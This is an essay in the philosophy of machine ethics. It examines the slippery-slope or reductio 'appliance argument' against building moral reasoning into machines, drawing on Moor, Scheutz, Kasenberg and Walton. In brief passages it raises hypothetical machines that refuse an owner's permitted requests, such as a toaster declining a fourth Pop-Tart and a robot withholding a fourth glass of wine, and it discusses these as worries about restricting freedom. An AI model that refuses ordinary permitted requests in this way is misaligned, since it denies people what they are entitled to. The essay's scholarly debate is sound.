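# Slippery-Slope Arguments Against Building Ethical Agency into Machines

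## What it means to build ethical agency into a machine

Machine ethics is the study of how to make machines that can reason about right and wrong and act on the result. Computer scientists and philosophers in the field expect robots and software to take on tasks in hospitals, on roads and in homes where a bad decision can hurt someone, and many of them conclude that such machines will need moral judgment. One objection, called the appliance argument here, is a slippery-slope argument. If the reasons for putting moral reasoning into a care robot or a driverless car are good ones, they seem to hold for kettles, fridges and alarm clocks too, and a kettle with moral reasoning is absurd. *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents* (van Wynsberghe and Robbins, 2018) makes this objection in passing, during a wider attack on the field. Whether it succeeds depends a good deal on what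 counts as moral reasoning in a machine.

### Machine ethics as a field

According to *What Should We Want From a Robot Ethic?* (Asaro, 2006), "ethics in robotics" can mean at least three things: the ethical systems inside robots, the ethics of the people who design and use robots, and the ethics of how people treat robots. Machine ethics concerns the first. An engineers' code of conduct binds engineers, and a hospital rule about who may operate a lifting robot binds nurses. A robot could comply with every such rule without containing anything that represents a moral consideration. Asaro wants all three questions treated together because a robot never works apart from the people around it. *Artificial Moral Agents* (Misselhorn, 2022) also distinguishes "artificial morality", the branch of AI that tries to build moral capacities, from "machine ethics", the philosophical discipline that examines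 the attempt. Most writers use "machine ethics" for both.

Isaac Asimov's robot stories, in which the three laws governing robots often conflict, had made the idea familiar by 1950. Mitchell Waldrop used the term "machine ethics" in *AI Magazine* in 1987. The field took shape in 2005, when the American Association for Artificial Intelligence held a symposium on the subject. Its proceedings include a proposal to build ethical robots with deontic logic (the logic of obligation and permission), a discussion of utilitarian robots and a critical comparison of machine ethics with human ethics (AAAI, 2005). A special issue of *IEEE Intelligent Systems* followed in 2006. In that issue, *Why Machine Ethics?* discusses the growing need for "ethical subroutines" in autonomous systems (Allen, Wallach and Smit, 2006). Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen's book *Moral Machines* came out in 2009, and Michael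 and Susan Leigh Anderson's edited volume *Machine Ethics* in 2011.

Researchers have produced a modest number of actual machines. In *Implementations in Machine Ethics*, Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues (2020) searched eight databases for papers that either implement an ethical machine or describe one in enough detail for someone else to implement it. They found 49 such papers, covering 48 machines.

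### Four kettles

The 2006 special issue also contained the philosopher James Moor's classification of ethical agents into four kinds, which nearly everyone in the debate now uses. A single household object can illustrate all four.

An ethical-impact agent is anything whose operation has morally relevant effects, intended or not. Moor, in *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* (2009), gives the example of a digital watch that gets its owner to appointments on time. *Making Moral Machines*, the first comprehensive reply to van Wynsberghe and Robbins, uses a kettle, which boils water and can scald the person who pours it. Formosa and Ryan, the philosopher and computer scientist who wrote the paper, remark that "agent" is an odd word for a kettle because it does not act in any meaningful sense.

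A kettle becomes an implicit ethical agent when its designer, thinking of house fires, adds a circuit-breaker that switches it off if it draws too much current. The kettle behaves acceptably, but nothing in it represents fire, harm or any principle about them. Moor describes such devices as having designed reflexes, and he puts cash machines and cockpit collision warnings in the same class.

An explicit ethical agent represents moral considerations and uses them to choose what to do. Imagine a kettle with a camera, whose owner, an old man with shaky hands, asks it for boiling water. The kettle's program represents both his claim to run his own kitchen and the risk that he will scald himself, and has some way of ranking them. It then decides whether to boil the water, stop at a lower temperature or suggest that he wait for help. With a steadier user, or a child in the room, the same principles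 would give a different answer. This is what Moor means by acting "from ethics, not merely according to ethics". Misselhorn discusses a similar case, a robot vacuum cleaner with a ladybird in its path. Ordinary models cannot take the insect into account, but developers have tried to fit a prototype with an ethics module that does.

If that third kettle also had consciousness, free will and intentionality (the capacity to have thoughts about things), it would be a full ethical agent, like a normal adult human. Moor thinks researchers should leave this level alone for now and aim for explicit agents, which are ambitious enough to be interesting but don't require solving the problem of consciousness. Both sides of the dispute about appliances have in effect followed him.

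Some philosophers reject the scheme's vocabulary. Wandmacher (2016), in *The Bright Line of Ethical Agency*, argues that the "weaker" ethical agents are not agents at all. That may be right, but it does little to settle whether a machine should weigh moral considerations, since we can ask that question without using the word "agent".

### The line between implicit and explicit agents

Nobody in this debate objects to implicit agents such as the circuit-breaker. Formosa and Ryan say that the need for safe and reliable machines is uncontroversial, and they read van Wynsberghe and Robbins as holding that engineers should build implicit agents and stop there. The dispute is over the step from implicit to explicit agency, and the appliance argument depends on that step too. If the case for moral machines required only implicit agency in every device that can do harm, it would require thermal cut-outs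 and child locks, which manufacturers already fit. The case becomes absurd only if it requires a kettle that deliberates. A defender of moral machines who wants to stop at the driverless car has to explain why the car needs explicit agency when a cut-out is enough for the kettle. Both sides therefore need a reasonably clear line between implicit and explicit agency.

The line between machines with ethical agency and those without it is not very clear. Moor (2007), in *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics*, concedes that the difference may sometimes be "only a matter of degree", and Formosa and Ryan expect marginal cases. Wallach and Allen's book makes gradation part of the theory by placing machines on two scales, autonomy and sensitivity to moral considerations. As Misselhorn explains it, a hammer has neither, a child safety lock has no autonomy but some sensitivity, all of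 it due to its designer, and an autopilot has plenty of autonomy but little or no sensitivity. A kettle could move along the sensitivity scale by small additions (a sensor for small hands, an override for adult voices, an exception to the override) with no single addition marking the point at which it begins to weigh moral considerations.

Dyrkolbotn, Pedersen and Slavkovik (2018) propose a sharper test in *On the distinction between implicit and explicit ethical agency*. They object that Moor sorts machines by their internal reasoning, which in complex systems is often too opaque to inspect. Their own test relies on observable behavior and has two conditions. First, an observer's theory of which actions are ethical in a given situation partly predicts what the machine does, and predicts it better than any other known theory. Second, nobody can guarantee that the machine will always choose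 one of those actions. A toaster that electrocutes its user fails the test because it has malfunctioned, and the law of defective products covers the case no matter how intelligent the toaster is. A floor-cleaning robot passes if it generally avoids pushing toddlers down stairs because it reasons about the consequences, but comes with no guarantee that it always will. If it does push one, people can ask whether it had a good excuse. On this view, the law would have to judge the robot by something like the standard of due care it applies to people.

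A drawback of the test is that a machine whose good behaviour somebody could prove in advance would count as merely implicit, however much moral reasoning it did. The test also conflicts with Formosa and Ryan's classification of a standard sort of example. They describe a car that, when a crash is unavoidable, counts the pedestrians in each lane and swerves towards the smaller number because this maximises happiness. They class it as a simple explicit agent that engineers could probably build today. For Dyrkolbotn and colleagues, a machine that only computes the best outcome from a given set of numbers and a utility function is an implicit agent, much as a pocket calculator is not a utilitarian because it adds correctly. Since specialists disagree about the car, anyone whose argument relies on a firm difference between the car and the kettle will have to specify which account of the difference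 they are using.

### Two definitions of an artificial moral agent

A machine of the explicit kind is usually called an artificial moral agent, or AMA. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins define it as a robot that can reason morally about a situation without real-time input from a human user, and whose reasoning goes "beyond safety and security". Formosa and Ryan start from three criteria for artificial agents that Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders set out in 2004. Their AMA takes in information from its surroundings (interactivity), makes ethical judgments on its own (autonomy) and acts on them in complex and novel situations (adaptability). It may be a robot or software.

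The definitions agree that no human steers the machine in real time, but they differ over which machines to exclude. If a machine's reasoning only keeps people from getting hurt, Van Wynsberghe and Robbins would call it a safe machine, and they think the word "moral" misleads the public about what it is. Formosa and Ryan look instead at how the machine reasons. A robot that had an explicit duty not to injure people, and worked out what the duty required in situations its makers never foresaw, could qualify on their account even if it had no other moral concern. The difference matters for a machine like a kettle, because most of the harm it can do comes from scalds and fires. A definition that excludes safety therefore makes moral reasoning in a kettle look superfluous before anyone has argued the point.

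Formosa and Ryan also distinguish AMAs that handle one domain from AMAs that could handle moral problems in general. Most of the machines under discussion handle one domain, and a moral kettle's domain would presumably be very narrow.

Some definitions of an artificial moral agent (AMA) are looser. *Artificial Moral Agents* (Reiter, Norman and colleagues, 2025) quotes a recent survey that counts any agent capable of moral behaviour "or at least of avoiding immoral behavior". Taken alone, that wording nearly covers the kettle with a circuit-breaker, and it would make the appliance argument pointless. The two sides have something to disagree about only under the stricter definition, which requires an AMA to be at least an explicit ethical agent.

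### How engineers have built moral reasoning

Tolmeijer and colleagues trace the standard division of methods to a paper that Allen, Smit and Wallach published in 2005. In a top-down design the programmer writes a moral theory into the machine. A utilitarian version might take each person whom an action affects, multiply the intensity of that person's pleasure or pain by its duration and its probability, and add up the results:

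total net pleasure = Σ (intensity × duration × probability)

The machine calculates a total for every available action and picks the action with the highest one. Finding the numbers to add up is harder than the arithmetic, which is trivial. A Kantian version would instead check whether the rule behind an action could hold as a universal law without contradiction.

Bottom-up designs learn from examples instead of applying a stated theory. The engineer trains a system, typically a neural network, on many cases that people have already judged, and hopes that it will generalise to new ones. Such a system may give sensible verdicts but be unable to state a principle that supports them, a problem now familiar from large language models. Hybrid designs combine top-down and bottom-up methods. Ronald Arkin's design for military robots treats the laws of war as fixed constraints on what the robot may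 do, and adds a module that can tighten those constraints in response to the effects of the robot's actions.

One of the earliest working examples, also a hybrid, was MedEthEx, a program that Anderson, Anderson and Armen (2006) described in *An Approach to Computing Ethics*. It dealt with one kind of medical dilemma, whether a health-care worker should accept a competent adult patient's refusal of treatment or try again to change the patient's mind. Three duties bear on the choice, which are to respect the patient's autonomy, to avoid harm and to do good. The team described each case by numbers recording how far either course would satisfy or violate each duty. They had no rule for cases in which the duties conflict, so they had the program look for one using inductive logic programming, a technique that searches for a general rule to fit a set of examples. The examples were cases where the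 team believed that ethicists agreed about the answer. The dilemma allowed 18 combinations of the three duties, and the team reported that four training cases were enough to yield a principle that covered the rest.

The result was elegant, but it covered only two possible actions and assumed a consensus about the right answers. MedEthEx also only gave advice. Misselhorn cites it as a system with high moral sensitivity and little or no autonomy, so it is not an AMA under either definition above. Later work has often kept to the advisory role. IEAI's *METHAD*, a now-finished project at the Technical University of Munich, aimed to build an explicit ethical agent to advise physicians and tried several forms of reinforcement learning. According to Reiter and colleagues, developers generally test their prototypes in controlled settings, without the unexpected dilemmas of real use.

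### The reasons for building them

Earlier critics had argued directly against AMAs. Joanna Bryson, for instance, wanted robots to remain instruments in human service, and Ryan Tonkens doubted that people could ever agree on which ethical theory to program. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins instead collected the reasons that machine ethicists give in favour of AMAs and asked whether any of them was good enough. They announce six reasons but discuss seven under separate headings, and their conclusion leaves out the prevention of harm, which brings the count back to six. Formosa and Ryan count seven. The list below combines the complexity of modern robots and their inevitability into one reason.

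- Robots will unavoidably enter morally salient contexts, meaning settings where what they do or fail to do can wrong or harm someone, and they will be too complex for engineers to foresee and pre-program every response.
- Machines can injure people, and moral competence is the way to minimise the injuries (the only way, according to the roboticist Matthias Scheutz).
- The public will trust autonomous machines more readily if the machines have moral competence.
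- A machine that can evaluate a request can refuse an immoral one, unlike the robot in the film *Robot & Frank*, whose owner talks it into helping with burglaries.
- Machines might be better moral reasoners than people, since they do not tire and have no favourites.
- The attempt to program ethics will teach people something about ethical theory and about their own morality.

Van Wynsberghe and Robbins point out that these reasons depend on one another: robots are coming and could harm us, so they should be artificial moral agents (AMAs). When they examine the claim of inevitability, they ask how much counts as a morally salient context or as harm, which leads them to the examples of the fridge and the kettle.

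## The argument from kettles and fridges, premise by premise

The kettle and the fridge came into the debate through Matthias Scheutz's 2016 claim that any ordinary decision in daily life can become morally charged. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins start from this claim and conclude that nearly every device in a house would need moral reasoning. Their argument has a gap, because Scheutz was talking about machines that make decisions and a kettle makes none. The argument can be repaired, but it then covers fewer appliances and has a less shocking conclusion.

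### What Scheutz claims

Scheutz made the remark in a chapter on designing autonomous agents. He has in mind situations where an artificial agent may harm someone whatever it does, even if it does nothing. Suppose a household robot is carrying a pot of tea across a living room when an old man stumbles in front of it and a toddler crawls up behind. Choosing a route was an ordinary decision a moment ago, but now either stopping or swerving could hurt somebody. Scheutz claims that this can happen, but in the sentence his critics quote, he doesn't say how often it happens or how likely it must be before a designer should prepare for it.

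His claim that moral competence is the only way to minimise harm comes from the same chapter. He wants robots that can detect and resolve such situations much as people do. The claim would be false if it covered every machine. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins point to the sensor on a lift door, the guard on a lawn mower and the light that warns of a hot stovetop, all of which prevent injuries without moral competence. The claim is more plausible for cases like the tea robot's, since a better sensor will not settle whom to put at risk.

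Scheutz's other papers are also about robots that live among people. In *The Case for Explicit Ethical Agents*, Scheutz (2017) argues that "all" cognitive systems meant for human social contexts urgently need moral competence, which is the ability to judge situations by norms and values and make sound decisions on that basis. They need it because people hold one another to norms, from etiquette to law, and a robot that fails to meet those expectations risks causing harm. He adds that no cognitive architecture (the overall design of an artificial mind) yet had even rudimentary moral competence.

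An earlier paper shows how much he would ask of such a machine. Malle and Scheutz (2014), in *Moral Competence in Social Robots*, divide human moral competence into four components and ask how to equip a robot with each:

- a system of norms, with the language and concepts needed to communicate about them
- moral cognition and affect
- moral decision-making and action
- moral communication

A kettle with all four could discuss its norms with its owner. That makes moral reasoning in every appliance look even more ridiculous, but it is also a good reason to doubt that Scheutz had appliances in mind. His "all" is the closest he comes to a universal claim, and it covers only cognitive systems in social settings.

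### From factory robots to the kettle

Some writers use "morally salient contexts" to mean particular settings, such as hospitals, childcare or the military. Scheutz's description is not limited in this way, and van Wynsberghe and Robbins complain that it doesn't specify how autonomous the robot is or what counts as harm. They note that a robot must be autonomous if it has to choose between acting and not acting. They therefore credit Scheutz with the view that "any autonomous robot interacting with a human user" should have moral reasoning if it could harm that user. The wording is theirs, but it is a reasonable paraphrase of what he wrote in 2017.

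Van Wynsberghe and Robbins first apply Scheutz's view to industrial robots, which work near people, have seriously injured and even killed some of them, and vary in how autonomous they are. They infer that, on his view, industrial robots ought to be AMAs too. They don't call this result absurd, and it isn't obviously so, since a factory arm that plans its own movements around workers is a fairly natural candidate for the kind of reasoning Scheutz wants.

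Van Wynsberghe and Robbins next widen the notion of harm. Home robots will probably join the Internet of Things, the network of everyday objects that exchange data online, and hackers or outside companies may then get hold of personal information. People whose data fell into the wrong hands have been refused mortgages, stalked, blackmailed and harassed online. If harm includes this, and if any machine that could cause harm needs ethical reasoning, then so does every device a person uses in a day: "your tv, phone, fridge, alarm clock, kettle, etc." They then generalise to any technology that could do harm, "physical or otherwise", and call the result "simply untenable" without explaining the phrase.

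Set out in steps, the argument runs as follows.

1. Any autonomous machine that can harm people should have moral reasoning.
2. Harm includes the misuse of personal data.
3. Almost every connected device can do harm of that kind.
4. So almost every connected device must be an AMA.
5. That is untenable.
6. So premise 1 is false.

The premise about data is the least controversial. *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (Poulsen, Byford and colleagues, 2019) is a joint reply consisting mostly of separate answers from its eight co-authors. One of them, the technologist Ben Byford, agrees that harm should include indirect harm in an age of digital banking and social media. But the argument depends on this premise less than its place suggests. A kettle with no internet connection has no data to leak, but it can still scald someone. The wider notion of harm matters for the television,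 the phone and the alarm clock, which rarely injure anyone. A defender of Scheutz could not avoid the argument by limiting harm to bodily injury, because the argument would still apply to the kettle.

Premise 3 is true if "can do harm" includes harm that other people do using the device. Kasenberg, a student of Scheutz's, answered the critique in a blog post called *Moral Toasters and an Internet of Ethical Things*, which describes connected appliances as notoriously insecure. But when a hacker reads the data on a fridge, the hacker does the harm, and it is hard to see how moral reasoning in the fridge would stop him. Better encryption might, so even where the risk is real, it may be a reason for better security and not for an AMA.

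### The missing autonomy condition

The most serious problem is that van Wynsberghe and Robbins start with autonomous robots but drop the word "autonomous" partway through. Their industrial robots have "divergent levels of autonomy", so some may have very little. For the home, they write of "interaction with a machine that might cause harm", and they finish with "any technology that one interacts with". They raise the level of autonomy as an open question but move on to household devices without answering it.

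The gap is easy to see in symbols. Let A stand for "is autonomous", H for "can harm people", C for "is a connected device" and M for "should have moral reasoning". Ignoring the "almost", premises 1 and 3 and the conclusion in step 4 are:

(A and H) → M

C → H

therefore C → M

A connected device can do harm, but M follows only if the device is also autonomous (A). The argument therefore needs a further premise, C → A, that connected devices are autonomous. Without it, the argument gives no reason to put moral reasoning into a kettle, which boils water when someone presses a switch and makes no choices.

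Van Wynsberghe and Robbins could instead delete A from premise 1, so that it becomes the claim that any machine that can harm people should have moral reasoning. The argument would then be valid, but it would be an argument against this broader claim, which someone could reject while still accepting the original premise.

One route to the broader claim starts from Scheutz's own words. If moral competence were the only way to minimise harm from any machine, and we ought to minimise harm, then a kettle would need moral competence whether or not it was autonomous. This gives van Wynsberghe and Robbins some textual support for dropping the autonomy condition, but only if they read the "only way" claim in its least plausible sense, as applying even to machines that a cut-out can make safe.

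How many appliances satisfy the condition depends on how autonomy is defined. Formosa and Ryan use a definition from computer science, under which a machine is autonomous if it can follow a complex algorithm in response to its environment without real-time human input. A car that can drive many routes is autonomous by this definition, but an ordinary kettle and a robot that can only follow one pre-programmed route are not.

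Autonomy can be defined more loosely or more strictly. In the joint reply, the philosopher Fabio Fossa objects that van Wynsberghe and Robbins start too broadly and that the debate concerns autonomous technologies, which he defines as artefacts that can carry out their functions without necessarily needing human intervention or supervision. A kettle that switches itself off might qualify, so this definition alone does not exclude appliances. Hooker and Kim (2019) define autonomy more strictly in *Truly Autonomous Machines Are Ethical*. They reject the common picture of an autonomous agent as one that sets its own agenda free of ethical constraints, and argue from deontological ethics (the ethics of duty) that ethics is an internal constraint on autonomy. In that sense no fridge is autonomous, but Premise 1 also becomes nearly empty, because an autonomous machine would already be ethical.

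### Whether a connected fridge makes decisions

The obvious defence of the argument is that modern appliances, unlike the old kettle, contain computers and sensors and act on what they detect. This helps, though an internet connection alone doesn't make a machine autonomous.

A fridge with a camera might upload a picture of its shelves every evening. The manufacturer's managers might sell the pictures to an insurance company, or a burglar might use them to work out that the owners are on holiday. In both cases people decide how to use the pictures, and the fridge runs the same routine. It would be different if the fridge ordered food and chose among suppliers, or if its program decided which companies could see the data. Kasenberg imagines a toaster of this second sort, which identifies what is in its slots, estimates the calories, and might refuse to heat a fourth Pop-Tart. It also reasons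 about who should receive information on its owner's diet, and keeps it from, say, a fascist's political campaign.

Appliances like these do satisfy the autonomy condition. But the more decisions an appliance makes, the less absurd it is to suggest that it should consider right and wrong in making them. A person's diet may reveal an illness or a religion. We would expect a housekeeper to be discreet about it, and it isn't obviously silly to want the same from a fridge that does the housekeeper's job. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins need an example that is autonomous enough to fall under premise 1 but trivial enough that moral reasoning would still be out of place.

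I think such examples exist, although neither the kettle nor the talkative toaster is one. A better candidate is an alarm clock that reads traffic reports and moves the alarm earlier or later. It follows an algorithm in response to its surroundings, without human control, and an error could make its owner miss a hospital appointment, so it is an autonomous machine that can harm someone. Yet hardly anyone would want it to deliberate about its owner's interests. If moral reasoning in such a clock really is untenable, the argument against premise 1 succeeds with the clock in place of the kettle.

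### What "untenable" could mean

Kasenberg admits he may have misunderstood the word, and his post distinguishes several possible meanings. The argument is better on some of these than on others.

Van Wynsberghe and Robbins can't argue that building moral reasoning into a kettle may be impossible, because they explicitly leave aside whether anyone can achieve moral reasoning in a machine at all. If they did rely on this argument, the appliances would be irrelevant, since the problem applied equally to care robots. In the joint reply, the roboticist Alan Winfield wrote that the only explicit ethical agents in existence were a handful of laboratory prototypes, none of them a real-world robot.

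**Too costly.** Kasenberg agrees with the critics on this premise. Converting most objects into explicit ethical agents would take time, money and environmental resources that would very likely do more good elsewhere, and general-purpose ethical reasoning would probably need more memory and processing power than it would be economical to put in a toaster. But the resources needed depend on the design. Byford complains that van Wynsberghe and Robbins leave out "any technical deliberation", and suggests putting an AMA at the hub that the devices connect to, such as a central server or a computer in the home. One AMA could then support every appliance in the house, and the kettle itself would need very little memory or processing power.

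**Undesirable.** A moral kettle might be affordable and still make things worse. Kasenberg's concern about security is a particular problem for anyone whose argument starts from data harm. A kettle that weighs moral considerations needs information about the people in the kitchen, and may need a network connection to process it. The sensors and connection would create a privacy risk that the old kettle didn't pose. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins also worry, elsewhere in their paper, that a machine that evaluates requests may restrict its owner's freedom. Their example is an elderly person who asks a robot for a fourth glass of wine.

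On the strongest reading of **absurd**, moral reasoning in an appliance makes no sense. Erica Neely, another co-author of the joint reply, says that toasters and microwaves lack interests and rationality, and that concepts such as moral agency do not apply to them. This is true of today's toasters, but the conclusion in step 4 is about what manufacturers ought to build, and a redesigned toaster could have capacities that present ones lack. Kasenberg calls the idea of moral appliances extreme but not incoherent, and his ability to describe one in detail supports him. The idea may still seem silly, but that is weaker evidence against it than a contradiction would be.

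Van Wynsberghe and Robbins probably mean something close to "undesirable", in that moral reasoning in such devices would be pointless. They mention that microwaves and coffee machines work well in hospitals without it. They also note that people have always dealt with dangerous household technology by adding safety features or limiting where it is used. For example, people normally keep chainsaws out of daycare centres rather than building ethics into them.

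### What "must" could mean

Van Wynsberghe and Robbins say that autonomous robots "should" have moral reasoning on Scheutz's view, and that appliances "ought to" have it, but in their final statement every harmful technology "must" be an AMA. Kasenberg says this could mean a duty to moralise every little object whatever the drawbacks, which he agrees is silly. It could also mean an obligation that we weigh alongside others, and that is stronger for machines with a greater impact on the world, such as robots. He doesn't find the second reading untenable, but he is agnostic about whether it is true.

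The choice matters because a reason still exists when other reasons outweigh it. If I promise to meet a friend but stop to help at an accident instead, I still have a reason to keep the promise. Similarly, the expense of a moral kettle shows that we should not build one, but it doesn't show that we have no reason to build one. The table shows the result for each combination.

| "Untenable" means | If "must" is an overriding duty | If "must" is one reason among others |
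|---|---|---|
| Impossible | There is no such duty | There is probably no such reason either |
| Too costly | There is no such duty | The reason remains, but loses |
| Undesirable | There is no such duty | The reason remains, but loses |
| Absurd | There is no such duty | There is no reason, if nothing at all favours a moral kettle |

We have to use the same sense of "must" in premise 1 as in step 5, or the argument equivocates. With the overriding sense, step 5 is easy to defend, but premise 1 becomes the claim that autonomous machines should have moral reasoning whatever the reasons against it. Scheutz speaks only of an urgent need. With the weaker sense, premise 1 is believable, but van Wynsberghe and Robbins would have to show that there is no reason to give an appliance moral reasoning, which is hard to do for the fridge that handles sensitive data.

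Formosa and Ryan read the passage in a third sense, as an argument about what will happen, because it appears under the heading "Inevitability". They take van Wynsberghe and Robbins to be asking whether a morally salient context makes it inevitable that a machine becomes an AMA. If it did, hospital microwaves would be turning into AMAs, and they aren't. This is a decent argument against a prediction, but it doesn't address a claim about what designers ought to do. Michael and Susan Leigh Anderson, replying in the same joint paper, say that what they consider inevitable is the need for machine ethics.

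I think the argument is strongest when "must" means "should, all things considered" and "untenable" means that moral reasoning in the device would not be worth having. Premise 1 is then the claim that any autonomous machine that can harm people should have moral reasoning. The traffic-reading alarm clock is a good counterexample. One counterexample refutes a universal claim, but it doesn't settle whether care robots or driverless cars should have moral reasoning. Still, a machine ethicist who wants moral reasoning in a care robot has to cite more than the robot's autonomy and its capacity to do harm. Since van Wynsberghe and Robbins say they aim to shift the burden of proof, that is a real but limited success.

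### Whether anyone holds the extreme view

The argument would matter more if some machine ethicists really did want AMAs in every appliance. It can still be useful if nobody does, because it may show where looser wording leads. Poulsen and colleagues write that "some think that all machines should be AMAs", but they don't name anyone, and a few lines later they describe the position as a belief about all robots, which is much narrower. They also use "AMA" loosely enough to include implicit ethical agents, which brings the supposedly extreme view close to the demand that manufacturers make safe products.

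None of the eight co-authors endorses the extreme view when discussing inevitability. Adam Poulsen wants explicit AMAs only "where it is possible and sensible", and thinks a surgical robot is probably not a sensible case, because ethical decisions could interfere with the operation and harm the patient. The Andersons say they may not want machines to make ethical decisions in some cases, such as where people disagree about the ethics. Alejandro Rosas, a philosopher, thinks programmers can implicitly build in all the ethical capabilities that the robots of his day need. Winfield doubts that it is wise to use AMAs in the real world at all.

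Journalists have sometimes included a wider range of machines. Great Bend Tribune's *Will your family robot share your family's values*, a newspaper feature about the Andersons' work, extends the need for "moral machines" to Siri and Alexa, the Roomba vacuum cleaner, a machine that folds laundry and another that cuts grass. The feature mentions that the voice assistants share information about their users with the manufacturers, which is the data harm that worries van Wynsberghe and Robbins. But every item on its list senses something and acts on it, and the list does not include a kettle.

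Kasenberg comes closest. He says that van Wynsberghe and Robbins are not really exaggerating Scheutz's position, although he adds that he doesn't speak for Scheutz. As evidence he mentions a paper in which he and his colleagues tested a method for resolving conflicts between norms. They used dilemmas that a vacuum cleaner might face if it had the goal of cleaning and norms against damaging itself and harming people. He has joked that the aim is to give simple robots as much inner turmoil as possible. But a vacuum cleaner is a convenient test case, and testing a method on one doesn't amount to recommending it for every home. Kasenberg thinks that converting all or even most objects would be overkill, and he supports the critics' call for a moratorium on selling robots that claim to have ethical capabilities. He says only that the world "might just be a better place" with moral toasters in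 it.

The toaster is now the standard example, but it comes from the replies. Kasenberg chose it for his thought experiment, Neely mentions it, and Formosa and Ryan attribute a "dumb toaster" to van Wynsberghe and Robbins, whose list doesn't contain one. The substitution changes the argument slightly. Formosa and Ryan's toaster is dangerous because it can burn someone, so their version doesn't use the premise about personal data. The toaster also makes the conclusion look more absurd than the original list did, because that list included the phone. A phone runs software that makes decisions on its owner's behalf, so the idea of giving it moral reasoning is much easier to take seriously.

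## Slippery slope or reductio: what kind of argument it is

Daniel Kasenberg gives the appliance argument two names. In *Moral Toasters and an Internet of Ethical Things*, he first writes that, according to van Wynsberghe and Robbins, a "slippery slope" runs from Scheutz's position to moral appliances. A few lines later he says they seem to be making a reductio ad absurdum. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins use neither name. The two are easy to confuse because both start from something that looks reasonable and end with something nobody wants. But a slippery slope in the usual sense is a warning about what will happen after a first step, while a reductio is about what a claim implies, so a reply that defeats one may be irrelevant to the other.

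### Six forms of argument

In a reductio ad absurdum, someone rejects a claim because it entails something false or unacceptable. Suppose a father tells his daughter that anything natural is safe to eat. She replies that death cap mushrooms are natural, so they would have to be safe too, and they are deadly. She isn't predicting that he will eat one. With P for his claim and Q for the claim that death caps are safe, her reasoning is:

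P → Q

not Q

therefore not P

An argument proves too much if the same reasoning, applied elsewhere, would establish something false. The argument is then faulty, though its conclusion may still be true. If a councillor wants to close a swimming lake because someone once drowned there, a colleague can answer that people have drowned in baths, and nobody wants to close the bathrooms. She has shown that the councillor's reason is not enough, but there may be better reasons to close the lake, such as a strong current.

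The sorites, or heap, is an ancient puzzle about vague words. Taking one grain from a heap of sand leaves a heap, so by repeating the step we seem forced to call a single grain a heap. Parents meet a version of it at bedtime: if nine o'clock is acceptable, so is one minute past nine, and so on until midnight. Jefferson (2014), in *Slippery Slope Arguments*, sets out the moral version roughly as follows, where A₀ to Aₙ are actions that differ only slightly from their neighbours:

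A₀ is acceptable.

For every i, if Aᵢ is acceptable, so is Aᵢ₊₁.

Therefore Aₙ is acceptable.

Philosophers disagree about which arguments count as slippery slopes. Govier (1982), in *What's Wrong with Slippery Slope Arguments?*, found that textbooks treated the subject in three different ways: as a matter of vague concepts, of treating similar cases alike, or of causes and effects. She distinguished four types of argument that people had called slippery slopes, and argued that two of them need not involve a logical error.

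In a logical slippery slope, someone opposes a first step because the reasons for it apply equally to a later, unacceptable case. A manager might refuse to let one employee leave early to avoid traffic, because everyone else in the office has the same reason. Jefferson's example is John Keown's argument against voluntary euthanasia. On one reconstruction, a doctor who agrees to a patient's request has already judged that the patient would be better off dead, and that judgment would also justify killing patients who cannot express a wish. Jefferson calls this a "no-principled-distinction" argument and treats the sorites as a second variety of logical slope.

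A causal slippery-slope argument says that a first step should not be taken because it will probably lead to worse ones. LaFollette (2005), in *Living on a Slippery Slope*, imagines a parent who tells a child not to make up an excuse for missing a friend's party, because each small lie makes a bigger one easier. Jefferson calls such arguments "empirical" and considers them the most common kind.

In a slope of precedent, each decision becomes a reason for the next because the cases are similar. A teacher accepts a late essay from a pupil whose printer broke. She then finds it hard to refuse a pupil whose laptop broke, and later one whose bus was late, until the deadline no longer has any effect. Courts face a stricter form of this difficulty because earlier rulings can bind later ones.

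### Walton's scheme

Walton (2015) argues in *The Basic Slippery Slope Argument* that earlier definitions were too loose to separate slippery slopes from ordinary arguments about bad consequences, such as an argument for declining a medicine because of its side effects. His 1992 book sorted slopes into those based on causation, those based on precedent, those that exploit vagueness, and a "full" type that combines all three, but it did not identify what they have in common. The 2015 paper proposes a single scheme for all of them.

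In Walton's main example, a father, Bob, advises his daughter Alice not to accept heroin at a party. Bob concedes that she could stop after the first few doses. At some point she would become addicted, but nobody can say in advance when. She would then be unable to stop before losing her health, her career and perhaps her life.

Put generally, an agent is considering an action A₀, which would lead to A₁, A₂ and so on up to Aₙ. This sequence contains a grey zone, from Aₓ to Aᵧ, with no definite beginning or end. She can stop until she reaches some unknown point in the grey zone, after which she has to continue. Since Aₙ is a catastrophe, she should not do A₀. Walton calls whatever pushes her along a "driver". In Alice's case the drivers are pleasure at first and withdrawal symptoms later.

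Walton breaks this down into ten characteristics. The table compares them with the appliance argument, taking the machine ethicists as the decision-makers and van Wynsberghe and Robbins as their critics.

| Walton's requirement | The appliance argument |
|---|---|
| 1. Someone is deciding whether to take an action or adopt a policy. | Met, loosely. Machine ethicists want to build AMAs, although the passage itself attacks a claim of Scheutz's. |
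| 2. A critic describes further actions that would follow from the first. | Missing. The fridge and the kettle are further cases of a principle, and nobody builds one as a result of building the other. |
| 3. Early steps look minor, and later ones have more serious consequences. | Missing. The examples go from factory robots, which have killed people, to kettles. |
| 4. Drivers make it harder and harder to stop. | Missing, unless the need to be consistent counts as a driver. |
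| 5. At first the agent can still stop. | Missing. There is no early stage, since anyone who accepts the principle is committed to the moral kettle at once. |
| 6. Later the agent loses control. | Missing. Machine ethicists can give up the principle whenever they like. |
| 7. Nobody can say beforehand exactly when that will happen. | Missing, because nobody loses control. |
| 8. From then on the agent cannot go back. | Missing. A manufacturer could stop making moral kettles. |
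| 9. The sequence ends in catastrophe. | Missing. A moral kettle would be pointless or expensive, but hardly a catastrophe. |
| 10. The critic advises against the first step because of the loss of control and the catastrophe. | Missing. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins conclude that a reason for building AMAs fails. |

The argument clearly meets only the first requirement. It arguably meets the fourth, because Walton says commitment can be a driver. For example, consistency requires a judge who convicts one defendant to convict another whose case is similar. But a driver in Walton's sense pushes someone from one step to the next, and van Wynsberghe and Robbins describe no steps.

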